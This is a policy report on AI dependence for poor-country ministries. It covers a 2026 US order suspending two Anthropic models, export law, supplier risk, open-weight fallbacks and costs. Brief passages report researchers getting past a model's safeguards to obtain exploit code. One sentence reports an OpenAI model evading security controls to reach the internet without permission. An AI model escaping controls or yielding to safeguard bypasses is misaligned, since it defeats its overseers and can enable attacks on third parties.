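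Current models can do more of a job unaided than either could. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had to describe their problem in a chat window, and some spent several minutes deciding what to ask. Shen and Tamkin think this effort helped the programmers learn, and that people would probably learn even less from AI agents, which need fewer instructions. An official can now hand over a mining company's whole proposal and get back a finished revenue model without having to work out what to ask about royalties.

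Newer models are also better teachers for people who want to learn. They make fewer mistakes and can build a practice case from a country's own tax code. This may widen the skill gap between people who use AI to learn and those who use it to avoid learning.

### How far does this carry over to a policy unit?

Trials of AI with officials, like the British one, have mostly measured time saved and satisfaction. None of the experiments that tested people without AI involved civil servants, judges or tax officials, and only the Nigerian trial and the Penda study took place in countries with a serious shortage of skilled people.

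The evidence applies better to some of a ministry's work than to the rest. Building a revenue model is much like programming, because both involve working with rules and formulas and finding errors. A junior analyst who pastes in a finished spreadsheet will probably learn little about mining tax, just as the programmers learned little about Trio. Routine letters and memos are close to the writing tasks Wu and colleagues studied, so officials can expect better drafts while they have AI but no lasting improvement.

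The support agents' experience is the least likely to carry over to governments. Their assistant had learned from successful conversations at the same company, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, and they saw what worked with thousands of customers. A small finance ministry may negotiate with one mining company in five years, and it won't know for a decade whether the tax terms were good. People learn little from following a suggestion if they never see the result, and following a poor one can be costly, as happened to the weaker firms in the Kenyan business trial.

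A ministry can use its own files to give staff some of the missing feedback. Staff could forecast the revenue from a mine that opened ten years ago, using only what officials knew at the time, then compare their forecast with an AI's and with the taxes the mine actually paid. They would get feedback within a day that normally takes ten years, though only on the kinds of mines the country has already had.

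Penda's design would also suit a ministry better than an ordinary chatbot, because officials would draft first and the AI would then point out serious problems. But Penda needed its own software, good records and managers who checked every week whether people were paying attention. A thinly staffed ministry may have none of these, and a minister who needs an answer quickly will probably not insist that the analyst draft one first.

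The experiments provide little evidence about the long run because most tested people within hours or months. A ministry needs to know who will be able to assess a tax holiday in ten years. Researchers in the Ghanaian civil service trial checked officials' work up to eighteen months after their course, so long follow-ups in government are possible.

A similar trial could resolve much of this. Researchers could randomly give some junior analysts an AI that answers right away, give others one that waits for their first attempt, and leave a third group to work as before. Six months later, all of them would assess the same tax proposal without AI, and outside experts would grade the results without knowing which group each analyst was in. If the effect were as large as Shen and Tamkin found, about 30 analysts in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect half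 that size would require about 115 in each group, so several countries would have to take part.

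## Who can withdraw or change the model a government relies on?

Four parties can withdraw or change a hosted model: the company that developed it, the cloud company that runs it, the developer's home government and the user's own government. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide within hours. This is direct evidence that a home government can cause a withdrawal, but the episode is not known to have done much harm to poor countries, so any account of how a longer or wider withdrawal would affect a ministry is an inference.

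### Who can do what

The developer has the most control. Anthropic, for example, decides who may use Claude, what it costs, which versions stay available and which requests it refuses. It can also keep what users send. When it launched its Fable 5 model, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate misuse, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An official who uploaded a mining company's confidential costs would have left a copy with Anthropic for about a month.

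A ministry can also buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but then a second company can cut it off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns a large stake. The American company apparently did so because the European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara. It restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

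The developer's home government can order it to stop serving a customer or set conditions for continuing. It can also demand data. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American investigators with a warrant can require an American company to hand over data it stores abroad, so keeping a ministry's files on the company's server in Nairobi would not protect them from such a demand.

The user's own government can ban a tool in its offices or block it nationally. It can also cut off access as a side effect of another measure. Uganda shut down the internet for several days around its January 2021 election, and an office that used a hosted model could have lost access to the model along with email.

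| | End access | Raise the cost | Retire or alter a version | Restrict uses | Obtain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its own terms |
| Cloud company | Yes, for its own customers | Yes, through its fees | It can stop offering a version | Yes, through its own terms | Depends on the contract |
| Developer's home government | Yes, by order | Indirectly | It can make changes a condition of access | Yes | Yes, by legal demand |
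| User's own government | Yes | Yes, through taxes or budget cuts | Only by negotiation | Yes | Yes, from its own offices |

One company can have several of these roles. Amazon sells access to Claude, provides computing power to Anthropic and is a major investor in it. Amazon researchers also wrote the report that led to the June order.

### June 2026, by date

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for finding and fixing security flaws.

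On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department for its evidence and legal grounds. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they also asked who in the administration could decide to restore access. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and American company with employees in Canada, then sued the US government. It claimed that it had a contractual right to Fable 5 and had built its product around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

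On June 26 the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI had received no such order but limited the release at the government's request.

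The department withdrew the licence requirement on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. It came back first on Anthropic's own products, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the restored model's stricter filter, which blocked harmless programming requests more often and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. From July 8, subscribers on several plans had to buy extra credits to use Fable 5.

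### Why did the government act?

The Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave the fullest public statement of the government's reasons. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks considered the flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the order after the company refused. Some reports also mentioned a fear that a group linked to China would gain access to Mythos's abilities, but those reports relied on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

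Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details, that officials had described the evidence only verbally, and that the bypass was narrow. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so if the government withdrew every model with one narrow flaw, it would stop nearly all new releases.

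Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported example was not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else someone might have done with a similar trick, which was presumably the government's main worry. Anthropic says government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, it is hard to see why the order had to cover every foreigner in the world.

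The two sides were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the American military use its models for any lawful purpose, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Some commentators suspected retaliation, but nobody has proved it. A ministry abroad could lose access to a model in the same way, because of a dispute it has no part in.

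### Is using a hosted model an export?

American export law covers information as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used these letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never as broadly as in the Anthropic directive.

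Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. For the first time, the department used these grounds to require a licence for all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

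Using a hosted model is probably not an export, because the weights never leave the company's computers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if the provider transferred no code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

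Rozenshtein, a law professor, nevertheless finds the government's authority plausible. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But this better justifies blocking those answers than blocking answers to a finance ministry's question about royalties. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the two.

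No court ruled on this. Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. When the department lifted the order, it reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Cyber Security News, 2026).

A new rule in November 2026 also left the question open, and it would not clearly prevent another letter like the one in June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries, but it does not treat remote use itself as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule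 also abolished an export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and nobody had ever enforced.

### How much did users lose?

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. They may have lost a promising tool, but most could go back to whatever they had been using the week before.

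The exceptions were programs that automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned about these in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* and advised customers to check which model their software was using. Some might have been using Fable 5 through another company's product without knowing it. A replacement such as Opus 4.8 was available, but an organisation might have had to test it or check its data rules first.

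In the mining case, a ministry with sixty days to answer the company could have waited 19 days for Fable 5 to return, or used another model that evening, so it would not have depended on Fable 5. The result could have been very different if the order had come after two years of use and covered all of Anthropic's models.

The order was also unusually easy to fight because Americans lost access too. An American customer sued, and members of Congress demanded answers. If Anthropic had been able to check customers' nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners, who have much less influence in Washington. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider nationality checks for their own staff. If AI developers adopt them for customers, another order could last longer abroad because it would do less damage in the United States.

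### Reactions in Africa and Europe

Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agreed that few institutions had depended on the two models. She was concerned that African governments had no warning, no right of appeal and no part in the talks about restoring access. She pointed out that putting an American company's servers in Africa would not fully solve the problem, because US export law generally applies to the company and its technology wherever the servers are.

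Abdillahi compares this to the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and American companies sold weaker security products abroad. She fears that AI will also come in a full version for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. Controls on encryption eventually became impractical, partly because of free alternatives and European pressure, and African countries benefited without having much say. Abdillahi wants them to negotiate as a group this time.

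The comparison only partly fits June 2026. Most Americans could not use Mythos 5 either, and Fable 5 came back for everyone at the same time. The closest thing to a two-tier system was the list of trusted partners, which favoured certain American organisations over both foreigners and other Americans.

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports sharp reactions from European politicians. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI critical infrastructure that others can unplug. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could end overnight. In the same article, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab criticized the United States, arguing that acting alone might give it more leverage at first but encourage its allies to depend on it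 less.

The European Commission had already published a plan for technological sovereignty on June 3, nine days before the order. The plan aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years, though the financing is not yet settled. Its strongest sovereignty standard would still cover only about a tenth of cloud contracts. Few poor countries could afford even a thousandth of that investment, so they will need cheaper protections, such as the open-weight models discussed in the next section.

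### Are AI companies a chokepoint?

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power well before the June order, in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what others are doing (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect").

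Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian-based service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payment for its oil.

The June order looks like a chokepoint. The American government had authority over Anthropic and used one letter to stop foreigners everywhere from using two models. There is also some potential for surveillance, because Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity involving the models to the American government. That should not affect a ministry doing ordinary tax work, but the ministry has no say in what counts as malicious.

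But a ministry can replace an AI model much more easily than a bank can replace SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so even a better system would be useless to it without other members. A finance ministry can get a good revenue forecast from a model that no other ministry uses. When Fable 5 went offline, officials could turn to OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer. A single AI company is therefore a weak chokepoint for most office work.

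A government with authority over several AI companies can cut off more of another country's access than any one company can. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for leading AI, and describes access as a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from its allies.

A ministry with two AI suppliers is less likely to lose both if they come from different countries. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each company has a 2 percent chance a year of cutting off the ministry for its own reasons, and each home government has a 1 percent chance of blocking all of its country's models. A ministry with one supplier then has about a 3 percent chance a year of losing its service. With two American suppliers, the chance of losing both is about 1 percent, almost all of it from the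 risk that the US government blocks them. With one American and one Chinese supplier, the chance of losing both is about 0.1 percent.

This assumes that the two governments act independently, which they might not do in a crisis. A Chinese model also has its own problems, such as refusing to discuss certain subjects. A second supplier is useful only if the ministry has tested its model and can pay for it.

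Farrell and Newman's theory applies better to chips than to chatbots. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American-headquartered companies. The Commerce Department also said countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. If a poor country rents computing power from a data centre in one of these five countries, American rules could affect its supply even if it never uses an American model.

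Woodward and Rogoyski are mainly concerned with cyber defence, where having the best model may matter a great deal. For a tax memo, last year's model may be good enough. A ministry is therefore less vulnerable than a national cybersecurity agency to losing the newest model, but equally vulnerable to an order covering every model.

### Retirement, prices and delayed releases

Companies retire models much more often than governments ban them. They usually announce retirements weeks or months ahead, but in August 2025 OpenAI removed several older models from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. After complaints, it brought one back for paying users within days.

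A spreadsheet built by a model still works after the model is retired. But if a tax office uses a model to select companies for audit, a new version may select different ones, and the office may have to explain why.

Testing each new version also takes time. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A ministry that spent two weeks checking each of five services with every version would need 30 weeks of work in about half a year, more than one official could do. It could skip versions only while the one it already used remained available.

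Prices can also change, though recently they have fallen. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, down from $10 and $50. A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose a health service answers a million questions a month, with 1,000 tokens for each question and its background material and 500 for each answer. It would pay $28,000 a month ($8,000 for input and $20,000 for output), down from $35,000. If the new version used 25 percent more input and output tokens for the same work, the saving would disappear.

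For a poor government, the end of free credits could be a much bigger shock than a price rise. In this example, a ministry that had been paying nothing would need $336,000 a year. This could easily happen after an agreement like Rwanda's if nobody had budgeted for the cost. A cheaper model could probably handle most of the questions for far less, so the ministry should check this before the credits run out.

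Developers can also hold back new models. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

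A ministry that is happy with its current model loses nothing from these delays. They may also protect it, since a more dangerous model could help criminals attack its computers. The larger risk is that selected organisations get a powerful model long before everyone else. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but limited the more powerful Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

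A poor country's tax office is unlikely to be on such a list. If attackers got hold of a similar model first, the office would have to defend taxpayers' records with weaker tools. But Woodward and Rogoyski caution that most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings. For now, many ministries would probably gain more from updating their software and changing default passwords than from access to Mythos.

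## How much control over its AI can a poor state afford?

The June 2026 withdrawal gave governments a reason to want more control over their AI, but control requires money and skilled staff. A poor state can afford to govern its own data, test the models it uses and keep a modest open-weight model in reserve, but not to make advanced chips or train a leading model. It could run a small model on its own server, but for a ministry with 500 users this would probably cost several times as much as a hosted service. An experiment in Portugal gives direct evidence that a locally run model can answer citizens' questions well, but the costs for a poor ministry are estimates based partly on prices elsewhere.

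### Eight layers of control

*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats control as a matter of degree across data, computing power, models and the values built into them. A ministry may fully control its data while renting nearly everything else. The costs below draw on *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, and on Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates for states with little AI capability. The figures for inference and staff come from the worked example later in this section.

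| Layer | What a low-income state can do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buy or rent them | About $2 an hour to rent one, or $30,000–50,000 per chip in a large new cluster |
| Data centres | Rent space or share a regional centre | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for national capacity to run models |
| Training from scratch | Share the work with other countries | $3–12 million in computing for the final run of a mid-sized model, and hundreds of millions for a leading one |
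| Adaptation | Own an adapted open-weight model | $3,000–150,000 in computing, and up to several million dollars in all |
| Inference | Use a hosted model, rent machines or own a server | $25,000–120,000 a year for 500 users, including staff |
| Data | Own it and decide who may use it | Modest, mostly for legal and administrative work |
| Testing | Write its own questions and share technical tests | A few days of staff time, or tens of millions of dollars a year for a national testing and training programme |
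| Skilled staff | Employ a few and share specialists | About $25,000 a year for each engineer (assumed) |

Adapting a model costs far less than training one. Switzerland's Apertus, which has 70 billion weights, took about 6 million chip-hours to train, or about $12 million at $2 an hour, the rate implied by the reported cost of a smaller American model. Singapore's SEA-LION team adapted an existing model of the same size to Southeast Asian languages with about 76,000 chip-hours, or roughly $150,000 at the same rate. These figures cover only the final run. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and failed attempts bring total computing to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Data and salaries add to the cost.

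Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, partly to learn how. It switched to adapting other developers' models once better ones were available under licences that allowed wide use. Later it cut its largest model from 70 billion weights to 27 billion because users in the region wanted something cheaper to run. A poor state could start with adaptation, though its engineers would miss some of what Singapore's engineers learned by training models from scratch.

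Singh and Sengupta point out that a law requiring data to be stored in the country may still let foreign companies manage and use it. To own its data, a ministry also needs the legal right to refuse those companies access.

Spending heavily on one layer brings diminishing returns. In Singh and Sengupta's model, the share of full control that a country gets over a layer is 1 − e^(−*a* × spending), where *a* measures how well the country turns money into working capacity. If *a* is 0.5 per million dollars, the first million buys 39 percent of full control, the second adds 24 points and the third 14. If weak institutions lower *a* to 0.1, three million dollars buys 26 percent instead of 78. These invented values show why a poor state should be wary of copying a rich one's budget. The model also gives a bonus for having both data and computing power, which is zero if either is missing. A new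 data centre with no usable government records would therefore earn no bonus.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best hosted one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

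Other measures show a somewhat larger gap. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or similar ones. A ministry should therefore learn more from testing models on its own unpublished questions about its tax code than from a public ranking.

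Even a ten-month delay would matter little for most tax memos. The larger problem is that few ministries could run the best open-weight models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 advanced chips for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Renting that many around the clock at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.1 million a year. Models that fit on a single server are further behind the leaders than Kimi is.

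### A local model for public services

Smaller models can still be good enough for some government work. Portugal's official website has had a chatbot since January 2025 that helps people navigate more than 2,300 public services. A large technology company runs it. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative they built at the University of Lisbon, which runs on local machines. It searches the website's pages and gives up to three relevant documents to an open-weight model, which uses them to write an answer.

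The researchers tested both systems on 292 questions. Half were direct, and the other half asked the same things with extra background, as a member of the public might. Another language model compared each answer with a correct one and scored it from 0 to 5. On the direct questions, a local model with 70 billion weights scored 4.14 and the official chatbot 4.02. On the longer ones, they scored 3.97 and 4.01, so the two performed about equally well.

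Both the model's size and the documents mattered. A version with 8 billion weights scored only 2.84 on the direct questions even with the documents, while the larger model scored 3.53 without them. It also refused 6 percent of the questions within its subject because it misclassified them as off-topic. Refusing is safer than inventing a procedure, but the people asking would still need help from someone else.

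This is good evidence that a ministry can answer routine questions without a hosted model. It is weaker evidence about policy advice, because finding the right form is much easier than judging a mining company's tax proposal. The researchers' 70-billion-weight model was developed from the same model that graded the answers, so the grading may have favoured familiar wording. The researchers also had a model already adapted to Portuguese, and many countries have no such model for their own languages.

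### A ministry with 500 users

Suppose 500 officials each ask ten questions a day, 220 working days a year, for a total of 1.1 million questions a year. Each question, including its accompanying documents, uses 3,000 tokens of input, and each answer uses 500 tokens of output.

In October 2026, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its hosted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At those prices, the ministry would pay $6,600 a year for input and $5,500 for output, or $12,100 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 would cost twice as much and Claude Fable 5.2 four times as much.

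The alternative is a server like the one in Lisbon, which had ten mid-range graphics chips. When 100 people used its 70-billion-weight model at once, they typically waited 23 seconds for 100 tokens, or about 75 words. With 500 people, the wait was a minute. The ministry's officials would ask about ten questions a minute on average, so usually far fewer than 100 would be waiting at once.

The other costs are assumptions:

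- The server costs $150,000 and its backup power supply $30,000, and both last four years.
- Repairs cost $15,000 a year.
- The server and its cooling draw 6 kilowatts day and night, at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.
- An engineer costs $25,000 a year. The server needs two, so that one can cover for the other, and the hosted service needs half of one's time.

| Yearly cost | Hosted model | Own server |
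|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $12,100 | – |
| Server and backup power | – | $45,000 |
| Repairs | – | $15,000 |
| Electricity | – | $10,500 |
| Staff | $12,500 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$24,600** | **$120,500** |

The server costs nearly five times as much and runs a weaker model. For the extra $96,000 a year, the ministry gets more privacy and a service that no foreign company can switch off. The server would become cheaper only if the ministry used about nine times as many tokens, and at that volume it would be so busy that a typical answer could take five minutes.

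How a company charges can matter more than where the model runs. A subscription for every official at, say, $25 a month would cost the ministry $150,000 a year, more than the server. Paying by the token is much cheaper for light users, but someone then has to set up a simple chat page and monitor spending.

The ministry could also use the hosted model every day and keep a downloaded open-weight model in reserve. If the hosted service failed, engineers could load the stored model onto four rented chips for about $8 an hour in total. Running it for 19 days, as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, would cost roughly $3,600. A one-week practice run each year would cost about $1,300, and another half of an engineer's time would cost $12,500. The total of $38,400 is less than a third of the cost of owning a server. The ministry should make arrangements with more than one rental company in advance.

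### What each option protects against

A second hosted supplier protects a government against losing the first, and it costs little to keep in reserve because the government pays only for the tokens it uses. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. They advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a download site can close.

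Running a model locally also protects confidential files and keeps the service going when the internet is down, but it doesn't protect against a broken chip or an engineer's resignation. Lu and colleagues describe a compromise in which a government pays for its own copy of a commercial model in an approved data centre. The data stay in a controlled place and the version doesn't change unexpectedly, but the arrangement saves money only if the government uses the model heavily.

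Poor countries could get a much better model for the same money by pooling their funds. If ten governments shared the $1.1 million cost of renting 64 chips, each would pay about $112,000 a year before staff, slightly less than the server in the example costs. They could run one model nearly as good as the leading ones instead of ten weak ones. But they would depend on each other to keep paying, and on the host country to keep the centre open. Europe already has shared supercomputers, and the United Arab Emirates has financed one in India that uses American chips.

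A national model mainly protects a country against neglect of its languages and laws. It is poor value as insurance against a provider withdrawing access, because a downloaded model offers that protection for almost nothing. Building a system also doesn't ensure that it works. Lu and colleagues cite New York City, which spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot and then shut it down because its advice was unreliable.

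### Can a ministry count on open-weight models?

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a ministry that relied on them would have to watch for political slant. Ergo offers an American alternative that trails the Chinese models by about three months. A ministry could store both, since storage is cheap.

Either China or the United States could restrict the supply of Chinese open-weight models. Analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China might hold back future models, for example after criminals used one against Chinese interests. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to the models. A group representing 179 technology founders and companies and a coalition including Microsoft and Nvidia objected, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite case in Washington. American limits would not erase a copy on a ministry's own disk,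 but they might stop American cloud companies from running the model.

Releases could also end for commercial reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Developers spend millions training models that others can use without paying them, so they need another source of income. If releases stopped, a stored model would keep working and officials could give it new laws to read, but it would steadily fall behind newer models.

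The cost of replacing the AI would fall too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes $12 million of computing to train today would take about $1.5 million in two years. A group of countries could probably afford that, provided they had people who knew how to train one.

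American law could still apply to a local data centre run by an American company. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, warn that companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and models on terms that may leave the seller in control. They compare this to the Middle East in the 20th century, where foreign oil companies obtained exclusive rights over land from formally sovereign governments. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. The oil companies came for a resource that existed only in certain places, whereas a ministry can buy AI from several countries. But the warning is still useful to buyers. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

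The need for staff is harder to avoid. The server in the example requires two engineers, and a small finance ministry may have only two people who can build a revenue model. If it assigns them to run the server, it will have more control over its AI but be less able to judge the AI's advice. For such a ministry, a hosted model with a stored fallback is probably the better choice, unless a university or a shared government office can run the server.

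### Negotiate together or own small models?

Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council thinks African governments should start by negotiating as a group. Local data centres take years to build, and Abdillahi estimates that developing AI capacity across the continent could take five to ten, but foreign governments are deciding about access now. Countries that negotiate separately have little leverage and accept poor terms. A joint position through the African Union or a regional body could win African countries a formal part in talks about restoring access, though Abdillahi acknowledges that these institutions move slowly. Fifty-four states endorsed an African declaration on AI in April 2025, so they have some common ground.

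Wayan Vota, who co-founded the technology and development website ICTworks, proposes in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor* (2026) that African countries own small models for essential services and borrow the strongest foreign ones on terms that let them leave. No one in Washington can switch off a model stored on a health worker's phone. If foreign access ended, the country would miss the next improvement but keep the service it had.

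Vota's example is InkubaLM, a model with 400 million weights that the South African company Lelapa AI trained for five African languages. Such work is clearly needed, since only about 42 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages have meaningful support from language models. But Vota concedes that Lelapa still rents its chips overseas, and that most chips and base models will keep coming from abroad.

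This plan suits a phone app that answers a few kinds of health question better than a finance ministry. In the Portuguese test, a model with 8 billion weights did much worse than one with 70 billion, and InkubaLM is one-twentieth the size of the 8-billion-weight model. A ministry that wants a fallback for policy work will need a larger model and a server to run it on.

Abdillahi's plan has a different weakness. African governments buy too little AI to have much leverage over a supplier. The June order applied even to close American allies. A promise of advance notice would help a ministry prepare, but an American government might break that promise if it saw a security emergency.

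The two plans are fairly compatible because Vota also wants countries to act as a bloc, pooling their demand for cheap devices and paying for shared models and language data. Governments that can manage without a supplier for a few months will negotiate with more confidence. Abdillahi's point about timing is right for data centres, but a ministry can download an open-weight model within days, without waiting for 54 governments to agree.

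A fallback is useful only if the ministry can switch to it. *Who Can Change Course?*, which treats ownership as only part of practical autonomy, illustrates this with two hypothetical hospitals. In one, a committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to work without it. The other could easily move to a different system, but nobody there has to respond to evidence that it should. Owning the servers would not by itself solve either hospital's problem.

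The review doesn't test whether institutions with better arrangements get better results. But it suggests sensible evidence to look for, such as a successful trial move to another system, a funded plan for keeping the service running, and staff who still have the necessary expertise. According to the review, a list of other suppliers or a contractual right to leave is weaker evidence, and a domestic supplier may be no easier to leave than a foreign one. By this standard, the ministry with 500 users would learn more about its control over AI from the $1,300 practice week than from buying the $150,000 server.

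## Which expertise should a state keep, and what arrangements preserve it?

A state should keep the expertise it needs to choose its aims, judge advice and get by if a supplier leaves. It can share or buy much of the rest. Small states have shared central banks and courts for decades, which is direct evidence that depending on outside expertise can work. The evidence on preserving skill comes mostly from aid projects, aviation and experiments with people outside government, so we can only infer how it applies to a ministry that uses AI.

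### When is dependence acceptable?

Six island states and two British territories share the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (ECCB), which issues their common currency. According to the bank's *About the ECCB*, it serves just over 600,000 people. If each government ran its own central bank, each would serve an average of about 75,000 people and still need economists and bank supervisors. The same governments also share a supreme court.

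None of the islands could quickly replace the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (ECCB), so they depend on it. The IMF nevertheless thinks the common monetary policy has served the region well. Its *Eastern Caribbean Currency Union Faces Similar Challenges to Euro Area* (2015) lists economies of scale, shared risk and a stronger voice abroad among the benefits. Nobody can know how the islands would have done with separate central banks.

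The member governments control the bank they depend on. Under its founding agreement, reproduced in the Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), each government appoints a finance minister to a council, which normally decides by majority vote. The council appoints the bank's governor, and its decisions on monetary policy bind the bank. The bank's staff take an oath of secrecy. A ministry that uses a hosted AI model has no such rights over the company that runs the model.

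Members have also left. Trinidad and Tobago and what is now Guyana withdrew from an earlier currency board after independence, and Barbados withdrew from its successor in 1974. All three set up their own central banks.

Sharing one kind of expertise can make another more important. Van Selm (2023), in *Strategies for Small States*, points out that a country with little or no monetary policy of its own has to manage taxes, spending and debt well. The Eastern Caribbean governments shared a currency but kept control of their own budgets. The IMF (2012) warned that rising deficits and unsustainable debt threatened the currency union.

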